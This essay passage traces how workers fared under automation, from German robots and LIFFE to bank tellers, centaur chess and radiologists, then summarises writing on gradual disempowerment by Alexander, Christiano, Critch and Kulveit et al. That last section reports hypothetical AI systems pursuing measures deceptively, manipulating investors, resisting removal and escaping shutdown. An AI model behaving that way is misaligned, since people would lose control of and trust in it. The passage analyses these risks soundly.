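German manufacturers installed robots on a large scale without any single bargain of this kind, and the people already working in their factories still did well. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, matched social security records with counts of industrial robots from 1994 to 2014. They scored each of 402 local labour markets on its exposure to robots, based on the industries it started with, so a district full of car plants scored high. Local firms might buy robots because business was unusually good or bad, which would confuse cause and effect, so they relied on how many robots the same industries had bought in other European countries.

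Districts with more exposure lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to make up for them. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots* (2017), estimated that each robot meant about two fewer manufacturing jobs, or some 275,000 over the twenty years. But people who already worked in manufacturing were more likely to stay with their employer if their industry installed more robots. Many moved to different, often better, jobs in the same plant. The manufacturing jobs disappeared because factories hired fewer young people, which somewhat resembles today's fall in junior hiring. Young people in exposed districts also turned away from apprenticeships and towards university.

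Unions and works councils are a plausible reason why the incumbents did so well. Employees in any German workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, and a dismissal is legally void if the employer didn't consult the council first. In firms with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate over fundamental changes in production, and the council can force it to compensate workers who lose out. But the council cannot veto the use of robots, and it usually cannot make the firm hire apprentices. Under these rules, dismissing workers is expensive but not replacing those who leave costs almost nothing, which roughly matches the data.

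Volkswagen and the union IG Metall made the same kind of bargain in December 2024. They agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies, and to reduce the yearly intake of apprentices from 1,400 to 600. Weak sales and high costs caused those cuts more than robots did, but the deal shows clearly that protecting current workers meant fewer places for new apprentices.

The robot study mainly compares places and industries with more and fewer robots, so it can't show how much of the protection came from works councils. German law protects individual employees against unfair dismissal whether or not they have a council. Employers may also have kept experienced workers because they knew the plant. German industry was also exporting heavily and building many of the robots itself. In the United States, where unions are weaker and workers have less legal protection, Acemoglu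 and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that robots reduced overall local employment and wages. That difference is consistent with institutions having protected German workers, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Other evidence suggests that giving workers a formal voice can matter less than its supporters hope. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a German reform that removed the requirement for new stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Firms that kept the worker seats invested somewhat more in capital but paid much the same wages. Workers with a third of the votes can still be outvoted, however, so those who own the organisation and hold a majority ought to be in a stronger position.

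### The exchange that belonged to its members

The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) was close to a test of that idea. It was owned by its members, who included large banks and individual traders dealing on their own account. Traders stood in pits and agreed deals by shouting and hand signals. Their most important contract, introduced in 1988, was the Bund future, an agreement to buy or sell German government bonds at a fixed price on a later date. In 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), a Frankfurt exchange with no trading floor, began to offer nearly the same contract on screens.

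For several years London kept most of the business. Traders prefer to deal where other traders are, because they can buy and sell quickly there without moving the price, so the leading market tends to keep its lead. But if enough traders move to a rival, the rest are likely to follow. The DTB charged low fees and won permission to put its screens in other countries, including the United States from 1996. Its share grew through 1997 to more than half the trade by around the end of the year, and to almost all of it by the autumn of 1998.

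Members who worked in the pits had reason to prefer pit trading, and the exchange had been planning a larger trading floor at Spitalfields in east London. In 1998 it dropped that plan and built an electronic system instead. Trading began moving to the new system in November 1998, and the last pits closed in November 2000. Members also approved a restructuring that separated ownership of the exchange from the right to trade on it, which let them bring in outside investors. In 2001 they agreed to sell the exchange to Euronext, a group of continental exchanges, for about £555 million.

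Members' votes could control what LIFFE did but not where its customers traded, so the Bund traders would still have left for Frankfurt even if every member had voted to keep the pits. Owning shares did protect members financially, because they received part of the sale price whether or not they ever traded again. Clerks and other floor staff who owned no shares did not have this protection. Some traders moved to screens and did well, while others found that their skill at reading faces and voices in a crowd was of little use on a computer.

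In Chicago, where members also owned the big futures exchanges, floor trading lasted longer. CME Group, which by then owned both of the city's main futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits only in 2015, when the pits handled about 1 per cent of its futures volume. Members probably had more time because no rival could take the whole market quickly, as the DTB had, but that did not preserve the work.

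People at LIFFE had both ownership and votes, which are supposed to make up for lost bargaining power, but outside competition still forced them to give way within about two years. A vote protects a post much better if it also binds competitors.

### When the post itself survives

The current contract on the US East and Gulf coasts goes some way towards binding competitors, because it covers union container work from Maine to Texas. The International Longshoremen's Association, a separate union from the ILWU, struck for three days in October 2024 and settled the following January. According to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, nearly 99 per cent of voters approved the deal, which covers 24,000 workers. USMX's *Master Contract* (2024), named after the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, runs until 30 September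 2030. Until then:

- employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers;
- nobody may operate the cranes that load and unload ships by remote control;
- employers may not use automation or AI for clerical work;
- each newly deployed yard crane of the main types must have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.

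A minimum crew requirement protects posts, so when a crane operator retires, the employer has to put someone else at the controls. The union can call for an outside audit of any new technology, and an employer that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day. If that employer refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The protection is narrower than it may look. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with a few people in it would not count. The union also can't block a new machine for ever, because an arbitrator decides if local talks and a joint committee fail to agree on staffing. Union leaders told members new technology would bring no cut in staffing or hours, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, but the contract's article on technology leaves staffing largely to negotiation and arbitration.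 Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that semi-automated cranes still need less labour than older methods, even with an extra job for each crane. At one terminal in New Jersey, the added jobs are in maintenance.

Newcomers also start further behind as the contract goes on. In its first year, a new worker earns $27 an hour and an established one $45. In its last year, the rates are $30 and $63, so the starting rate falls from 60 to 48 per cent of the top rate. A newcomer can reach the top rate after four qualifying years, so this division is milder than the one between registered and unregistered men in 1960.

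Ports under a coastwide contract can still lose trade to competitors, because ships can switch to ports the contract doesn't cover. The West Coast employers' association reports that the share of Asian imports passing through Los Angeles and Long Beach has fallen from about 55 per cent in the early 2000s to less than 40 per cent, with Canadian, East Coast and Gulf ports gaining. It blames inefficient terminals, an explanation that suits employers who want more automation.

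A clearer example of a surviving post is the second airline pilot. Computers have long handled much of a routine flight, yet US rules require at least two pilots on flights by the major airlines, and large passenger aircraft elsewhere also fly with two. An airline therefore can't save a salary by leaving the seat empty, and neither can its rivals. When a co-pilot retires or becomes a captain, the airline must find another, so the rule keeps a way into the profession open for young pilots.

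Manufacturers have been interested in relaxing the two-pilot rule. Under one proposal, a single pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rested, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on the idea and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show such flights to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. They were concerned that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, and would have no colleague to notice mistakes. The agency has turned to research on better cockpit technology, so the rule stands for now but could change with new evidence.

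In the middle of the twentieth century, a long-haul airline crew could include a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpits of new jets. In 1981 a presidential task force found that two pilots could fly the next generation of airliners safely, and flight engineers gradually disappeared as airlines retired the older aircraft. The second pilot has lasted because regulators still think the job makes flights safer. Once they stopped thinking that about the flight engineer, the unions could not save the job.

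## Bank machines, chess and X-rays, 1980 to 2022

Few workers are protected by a rule like the two-pilot requirement. Yet computers spread through American banks and offices from the 1980s without causing mass unemployment, and economists explained why by looking at the tasks within each job. Their explanation fit bank tellers well until about 2010, when the number of tellers began to fall. In chess, human help made the best computers stronger for some years, but eventually it no longer did. Radiologists were still in short supply nine years after a famous forecast that software would outperform them.

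### A job as a bundle of tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as in adding up a column of figures. Driving through city traffic was not routine because nobody could write down all the rules that a driver follows. They expected computers to substitute for people in routine tasks and to complement them in tasks such as managing, selling and legal writing. They listed a bank teller's repetitive customer service among the tasks open to "substantial substitution", and medical diagnosis among those that computers would strongly complement.

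In their model, output is

*Q* = (*L* + *C*)^(1−*β*) × *N*^*β*,

where *L* is routine work by people, *C* is routine work by computers, *N* is non-routine work, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. *L* and *C* are simply added together because either will do. A routine worker therefore can't earn more than a computer would cost for the same work, and that cost keeps falling. Non-routine workers gain, because an extra hour of their work is worth more when there is more routine work to go with it. If *β* is one half and cheap computers quadruple the amount of routine work, an extra hour of non-routine work becomes worth twice as much. A lawyer who can search every past case in minutes, for example, can write a better argument.

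American job descriptions and employment records from 1960 to 1998 broadly fit the model. Autor and colleagues scored jobs on a scale that set the 1960 average at 50 for each kind of task. By 1998 the average job scored 62 for managing and dealing with people and 44 for routine mental work. The changes were greatest in the industries that took up computers fastest, and they were small in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Many people also kept the same job title while their work changed.

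Automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) explains this with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which production is a chain and failure at any step ruins the product. If there are ten steps and each goes right nine times in ten, only about 35 products in 100 come out well, and a worker who makes one step 99 per cent reliable adds three or four more. If machines perform the other nine steps perfectly, the same improvement adds nine. The employer then has more reason to pay for a careful worker, but also more reason to look for a machine that can do the remaining step, as the mill owners did when weaving was the bottleneck.

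Workers don't always receive the extra value. Autor points out that they gain little if many other people can do the remaining tasks. He cites American estate agents, whose average earnings did not rise with house prices because so many newcomers entered the trade. The hand-loom weavers faced the same problem.

The line between routine and non-routine work also depended on the technology of the time. In 2003 a programmer generally had to spell out what a computer should do. A neural network (a program that adjusts itself to fit examples) can learn a task even if nobody can state the rules. Autor and colleagues knew of such software but thought it had played little part in the spread of computers until then. Once neural networks worked well, doctors' inability to fully explain how they read X-rays was no longer a good reason to expect them to keep doing it.

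### When automation raises the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in the United States, but they have also set out the conditions under which automation raises both. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes three effects. The displacement effect lowers the demand for labour because machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production increases output, which requires more of the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect also raises it because technology creates new tasks for people.

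Suppose production consists of ten tasks and each task earns a tenth of the income. People do eight of them, and then machines take over two.

| | Tasks done by people | Output | People earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Machines slightly cheaper than people | 6 of 10 | 110 | 66 |
| Machines much cheaper than people | 6 of 10 | 150 | 90 |
| Slightly cheaper machines, and two new human tasks replace old machine tasks | 8 of 10 | 110 | 88 |

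With either machine, losing the two tasks cuts people's share of income from 80 to 60 per cent, so workers earn more in total only if output grows by more than a third. Even then, the owners of the machines gain faster. The slightly cheaper machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, harm workers more than the much cheaper ones because they displace just as many people and add less to output.

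The same arithmetic applies when machines replace people one task at a time. When people go from eight tasks to seven, output must grow by 14 per cent to keep their income from falling. When they go from two to one, it must double. If they lose the last task, which is the case economists' models of full automation examine, no amount of growth can maintain their income. Growth that has compensated workers for two centuries might therefore fail to do so later, even if machines took over tasks no faster than before.

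But the example assumes that every task always earns the same share of income. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, the people who do them can claim a larger share, and their income may not fall until very late in the process.

### Bank tellers before and after mobile banking

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of the tellers' most common tasks. The number of machines grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, but according to Autor the number of tellers also rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Tellers did become a smaller share of the workforce, though, because total employment grew faster.

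Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches to compete for customers. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other services. The first reason is an example of the productivity effect, and the second is an example of the rising value of non-routine tasks.

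On these figures, the cash machine deserves slightly less credit for sustaining teller jobs than the story suggests. With 13 tellers instead of 20 in each branch, banks needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the same number of urban tellers. With 43 per cent more, the number would have fallen by about 7 per cent, so something else, perhaps growth outside the cities, must have supported the national total. Autor adds that deregulation allowed banks to open more branches in this period. Some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines, and each would have needed more tellers. The machines may therefore have reduced the number of teller jobs compared with what it would otherwise have been.

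In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of bank tellers to hold steady, although it warned that customers were moving to online and mobile banking. *Tellers*, a page in its guide to occupations, put the number at 560,000 in 2010 and predicted 567,300 for 2020. The August 2026 version of *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025, 39 per cent fewer than in 2010, and predicts 294,500 for 2035. Household surveys show that much of the fall happened early. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists 342,000 full-time tellers in 2007 and 235,000 in 2016.

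The most likely cause is that customers stopped visiting branches. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that the share of customers who used a branch as their main way of banking fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, count more than 90,000 American branches at the peak in 2010 and roughly 20,000 fewer by 2023. Banks closed about 5 per cent of their branches a year in places where depositors were quickest to move money for a better interest rate, and less than 2 per cent where depositors were slowest. Depositors who move their money quickly tend to be younger and better educated and to bank by phone, so a bank loses less by closing their branch.

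That pattern doesn't prove that phones caused the closures, because banks were also merging and some were in financial trouble. *The demise of branch banking*, a study of 3,143 American counties over 26 years, found that closures were more closely linked to the technology banks used to process information internally than to online banking. Large banks used that technology to manage with fewer branches, while small banks tended to close branches when they were weak or merging. Either way, computers contributed to the loss of tellers' jobs by making branches less necessary, without having to take over tellers' relationships with small-business customers.

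The cash machine took over part of the teller's work in a branch that still needed people, rather like an automatic switch in a telephone company built around operators. Mobile banking let customers do without the branch. A study of which teller tasks a machine could perform might have missed this change, because demand for those tasks depended on customers visiting the branch.

Tellers who kept their jobs did fairly well. The typical teller earned 71 per cent of the median American wage in May 2010 and 84 per cent in May 2025, on the bureau's figures. This may be because the simpler work went first, leaving more demanding jobs, but wages also rose quickly at the bottom of the American labour market after the pandemic. The hand-loom weavers' pay, by contrast, collapsed while their numbers grew. Banks are unlikely to need many dismissals to cut teller posts, because the bureau expects them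 to cut about 4,500 a year while hiring about 26,800 tellers a year to replace people who leave.

### Chess players with computers

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played with a computer instead of against one. He wanted to combine the best of human and machine play, he recalls in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a chess program during a match in León, Spain, which ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, according to a passage of the essay quoted on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010). Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

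A few games of rapid chess are not much evidence, but the result illustrates how computers can complement people's work and still make some of those people easier to replace. The computers probably made both men play better, but they also reduced the world champion's advantage by giving his opponent something Kasparov had been unusually good at. An employer who had been paying for that skill would have had less need for Kasparov in particular.

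In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which entrants could use any computers and human helpers they liked. Two entries from Hydra, a powerful chess machine, went out early. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters, working with computers and colleagues, knocked out all the mainly computer entries except a team called ZackS, which then won the final. A forum post, *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, identifies the team as two amateurs with American ratings of 1685 and 1389, using three computers and four chess programs. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500.

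Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing their programs. They knew how to make the programs examine a position deeply, and when to trust one program over another. On this evidence, a team could pass the strict test of complementarity, since ZackS beat strong machines as well as strong players. But a knockout tournament has few games, and ZackS could consult several programs, so some of its advantage over a single machine may have come from the extra software.

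The human contribution then shrank, though it is hard to say when it ended. After 2005, the main freestyle events gave each side 60 to 90 minutes plus some seconds per move, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a University at Buffalo study. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reported that many players wanted slower games because these might give people a better chance to contribute. At a 2014 event, teams reportedly still won somewhat more games than unaided programs. That event and another in 2017 each offered $20,000 in prizes but failed to revive the old series, according to the forum writer Ozymandias (2019).

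*“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how chess programs had for years been too strong for a human partner to be worth having. The human's main job had been to choose between programs that disagreed. Programs with different styles have since made that choice useful again, but another program now makes it. A person probably stopped adding much at some point in the 2010s. Results are no longer good evidence of whether a person helps, because the best programs rarely lose. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw.

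Chess was unusually easy to hand over completely. The rules define winning, and both sides can see everything relevant on the board. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each within minutes or less. A bad move harms nobody, so no regulator has to approve the program and no court has to decide who is liable for its mistakes. The human partner also had no other duties, such as explaining a loss to a client. Even choosing between programs, which had seemed to need human judgement, was a narrow task with a clear score.

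People no longer need a grandmaster to find the best move, but chess has survived as a profession because tournaments for people ban computer help and spectators want to watch people compete.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Software that read medical images looked like the next case. In 2015 Bessen wrote that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that the software would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

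The software improved, and hospitals bought a lot of it. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. But demand for radiologists did not fall. The Mayo Clinic told *The New York Times* in 2025 that it employed more than 400 of them, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. She put radiologists' average pay at about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36 per cent over the same period, so the real increase was about 9 per cent.

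The figures for training places are the most telling, because in German car plants and New York composing rooms existing workers kept their jobs while openings for new ones disappeared. Radiology was still taking on more trainees nine years after Hinton's advice. If hospitals had followed it, the damage would have appeared slowly, because an American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. In Britain, a gap in training would have worsened a serious shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2025 that the health service had 29 per cent too few consultant radiologists.

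Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. Researchers who followed radiologists in Vancouver in the early 2010s found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time on interpretation. They spent the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. If software took over all the interpretation and everything else stayed the same, hospitals would need 36 per cent fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. The number of scans would have to rise by 56 per cent to keep all the current radiologists busy. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one over a couple of decades in an ageing population. The American College of Radiology's research institute has projected that demand for scans and the supply of radiologists will both grow substantially by 2055.

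The software also did less than its test scores suggested. Most programs looked for only one or a few conditions, such as a bleed in the brain or a nodule in the lung, whereas a radiologist has to notice any abnormality. Programs often did worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data, where the scanners and patients were different. Feedback is also slow, because a missed tumour may not come to light for years, and sometimes doctors never learn which reading was right.

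Law and liability can also keep radiologists in their posts, even where they add little accuracy. American rules require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and a hospital that let a program read scans alone would have to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer. But such rules can change. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for a program that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and passes the others to a radiologist.

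Breast screening is probably the part of radiology most like chess, because radiologists answer much the same question thousands of times and later diagnoses reveal many of their mistakes. In several European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram, so an obvious step is to replace one of them with a program and keep the other. A large Swedish trial has tested roughly that arrangement.

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. He still thought he was right about the direction and wrong only about the timing. The evidence so far can't refute that, but it does show that better performance on a central task was not enough to shrink the profession within nine years.

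### What makes a partnership last

Bank tellers worked alongside cash machines for more than thirty years before the number of tellers fell sharply. Someone studying banks in 2004 could reasonably have concluded that people and machines complemented each other, and would have been right at the time. Radiologists have worked with modern image-reading software for only about a decade, so their present success is weaker evidence about 2040 than it seems.

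A better guide is how easily somebody could make the person's remaining tasks unnecessary. A better program did this in chess, and a change in what customers wanted did it in banking. Changes in demand are harder to predict because they can remove the work without any machine matching the worker. For radiology, the development to watch is a general system that can read any kind of scan, look up the patient's history and discuss the result with the referring doctor. It would cover much more than the 36 per cent of the job that earlier software was aimed at.

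Varied work and slow feedback make that kind of system harder to build and test, so they should make a partnership last longer. Growing demand can keep people employed in the meantime, as it did for factory weavers. Licensing and liability rules protect workers however good the machine becomes, but a legislature can change them once voters or hospitals no longer think they are worth keeping. The preference for human chess players looks more durable than any of these, since it has survived programs that no human can beat. But it supports only a small number of professionals, and few patients would choose a less accurate diagnosis just to have a person make it.

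## How the argument for gradual disempowerment was built, 2016 to 2025

The argument for gradual disempowerment is about an economy that needs hardly any people. When weavers, dockworkers and bank tellers lost their work, the economy still needed plenty of others. Three writers worked out parts of the argument in online essays between 2016 and 2021, and Kulveit and co-authors put together a full version in January 2025. All of them faced the objection that companies have human owners and customers, and so would have no reason to stop serving people.

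### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people. *Ascended Economy?*, his 2016 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice.

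The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with another program. Each replacement raises profits. Later an automated investment fund owns the company, which now makes batteries for lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without producing anything that anybody wanted.

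Alexander took the objection about owners and customers seriously. He reasoned that the first companies must have sold to people, because there was nobody else to sell to, and that the companies supplying those companies serve people indirectly. People also put up the original money, so he thought they should remain "stockholders of last resort" however many funds stood between them and the companies. He could see only accidental ways for an economy to break away from human customers and owners.

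One was a closed loop, in which a company that makes mining robots out of steel and a company that uses mining robots to produce steel could trade with each other for ever. Something a little like this has happened on a tiny scale, when two pricing programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. The other was drift along a very long chain of companies, each serving the next one slightly badly. If 99 per cent of what a customer wants survives at each link, only about 37 per cent survives a hundred links. These figures are only an illustration, and Alexander said he didn't know how much of an economy could drift in this way.

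He did not expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before companies could build an economy around it. The ascended economy was his guess at what would follow if AI came to match people without such a sudden leap.

### What investors own and what they control

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason why human stockholders might not be enough. In the first part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), he notes that developers train AI systems by trying many variations and keeping the ones that score well. This works best for goals that are quick to measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade a voter to back its candidate, but it can't quickly test whether the voter has worked out which candidate would help create the society they want. A police force can count reported crimes more easily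 than actual ones, and that count falls if people stop reporting crimes.

Organisations pursued convenient measures long before AI. Christiano argues that AI would make the problem worse by searching through far more ways to improve those measures, including deceptive ones. At first people would notice the worst results and change the measures or ban the tricks. As the systems became more complex, people would need AI to make these corrections too, and they would have to judge its work by another measure.

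Investors would see their shares rise in value and would sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but Christiano suggests that their advisers would eventually manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Such an investor is like the manager who approves proposals without having studied the cases. People could therefore remain stockholders of last resort while controlling very little.

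Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. For a while people really would be getting richer, and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he also imagined people handing the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees", and gave two reasons they might be unable to go back. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone from removing them. Lost skills would be enough for the first reason to hold, as in a firm where nobody under forty knows the old work, but the second depends on AI systems that would resist removal.

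The 2019 scenario also depends on a technical failure. Christiano presents it as likely if researchers do not solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. If they did solve it, an investor could ask a trustworthy AI adviser whether the money had done any good.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, paid more attention to competition between the companies that use AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story that begins with several firms selling a "management assistant", software that analyses a company's accounts, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. Companies that don't use it begin to lose business, so nearly every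 industry adopts it.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Together they supply materials, buildings, power and robot-made machinery, so they no longer need companies outside this "production web". One of them develops an engineering version of the software, which can also improve the management version. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.

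Because human-run banks are too slow for them, these companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

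Critch then gives two more versions with the same ending. In the second, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

He calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, and explains it with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course, because wherever people still work more slowly than machines could, some company can gain by replacing them.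 Managers, engineers and bankers can be replaced in any order with the same result, as long as they are all replaced eventually.

If that is right, changing one company achieves little, because its rivals will take its customers. The members of London's futures exchange had this problem when their traders left for Frankfurt. Critch recommends building AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure. The ban on fully automated terminals in US East and Gulf coast ports reduces it on a small scale, because the ban applies to competing employers. Critch concedes that somebody still has to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry.

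The order in which people are replaced probably matters more than the story implies. AT&T's running costs would have risen if it had replaced only its operators, so an industry can stall partway through for decades. The order also affects who is left to object. If managers are replaced first, engineers can still refuse to maintain the system, and if engineers are replaced first, managers can still decide to stop. Critch's point is about where competition eventually leads, so it is little help in judging how much time people would have to intervene or whether they would do so.

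Competition explains fairly well why companies would stop employing people, but not why nobody could prevent them from using up the oxygen. To reach that ending, Critch also assumes that the companies' software has acquired goals that nobody fully understands, and that their facilities are too well defended for people to close.

### Six claims about institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built an argument that can do without those two assumptions. They make six claims, here in simplified form:

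1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
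5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If the systems fail together, people will probably become disempowered, perhaps so completely that they cannot feed or protect themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is deliberate and includes votes, boycotts and strikes, as well as everyday purchases. Implicit alignment doesn't require anyone to intend it. Companies have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook implicit alignment because we have never lived without it.

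Some explicit control depends on implicit alignment. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the workers, and a boycott works only if the company needs those customers' money. By contrast, a citizen's vote counts the same in law whether or not anyone needs that citizen's work. Much of the argument depends on whether officials would keep respecting the votes of people they no longer needed.

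An honest AI adviser would protect Christiano's investor, but not a clerk whose employer asks it how to manage without clerks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". AI systems could follow their instructions perfectly in every firm and government office while people as a whole lost their influence.

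### Why firms would keep replacing people

The paper gives four incentives for firms to rely more on AI and less on people. The first, competitive pressure, also drives the production web. It affects decisions as well as routine tasks, because a firm that waits for a person to approve each investment or order may lose business to a firm that does not. Competition therefore pushes firms to give AI real authority, in the sense used earlier, along with the work.

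The second is scalability. Training another radiologist takes years, whereas a company can copy a working AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Copies can work through the night, and one update can reach them all. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

The third incentive to replace workers comes from governance gaps. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules, payroll taxes and employment law, but few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. A firm may therefore replace a worker even when the machine would be no cheaper without these costs. If a worker receives 100 but costs the employer 125 after payroll taxes and insurance, a machine that costs 115 saves the firm 10, even though it is worse value for society on these figures. Parliament could close this gap by changing the tax, so this incentive is easier to remove than the first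 two.

The fourth is that people invest less in human skills before machines have made those skills unnecessary. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, and employers and governments will spend less on teaching it. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a further reason to use machines. American hospitals ignored Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which shows that the incentive can be weak when employers still need staff.

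Competitive pressure and scalability act on individual firms, and researchers can look for them in hiring, spending and working practices. The other two also depend on laws, schools and the choices of young people. All four are reasons for firms to replace people as far as the technology allows, but they don't establish that firms can do without people altogether. The paper assumes that the technology will eventually allow firms to replace nearly everyone.

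### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but lose most of their influence over the economy because their share of it shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormously productive.

A relative loss can become an absolute one when people have to compete for something scarce. Suppose people's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 5,000. They then have 4 per cent of all income, though they can buy twice as many manufactured goods if prices stay the same. But if a tenth of all spending still goes on land, its total price has risen from 10 to 500, and people who spend a tenth of their income on land can afford only 4 per cent of it. Those who already own land do well, since they can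 rent it out or sell it. The people at risk are those who own nothing that is in demand in the automated economy.

The paper also includes a curve, based on economic modelling, in which wages rise as automation begins and collapse as it nears completion. The curve is one scenario, not a forecast, and economists disagree about its assumptions. The earlier example, in which each of ten tasks earns a tenth of total income, gives a similar curve if people start out doing all ten tasks and output rises by 30 per cent each time machines take one over.

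| Tasks done by people | Output | People's share | People earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 7 | 220 | 70% | 154 |
| 4 | 483 | 40% | 193 |
| 2 | 816 | 20% | 163 |
| 1 | 1,060 | 10% | 106 |
| 0 | 1,379 | 0% | 0 |

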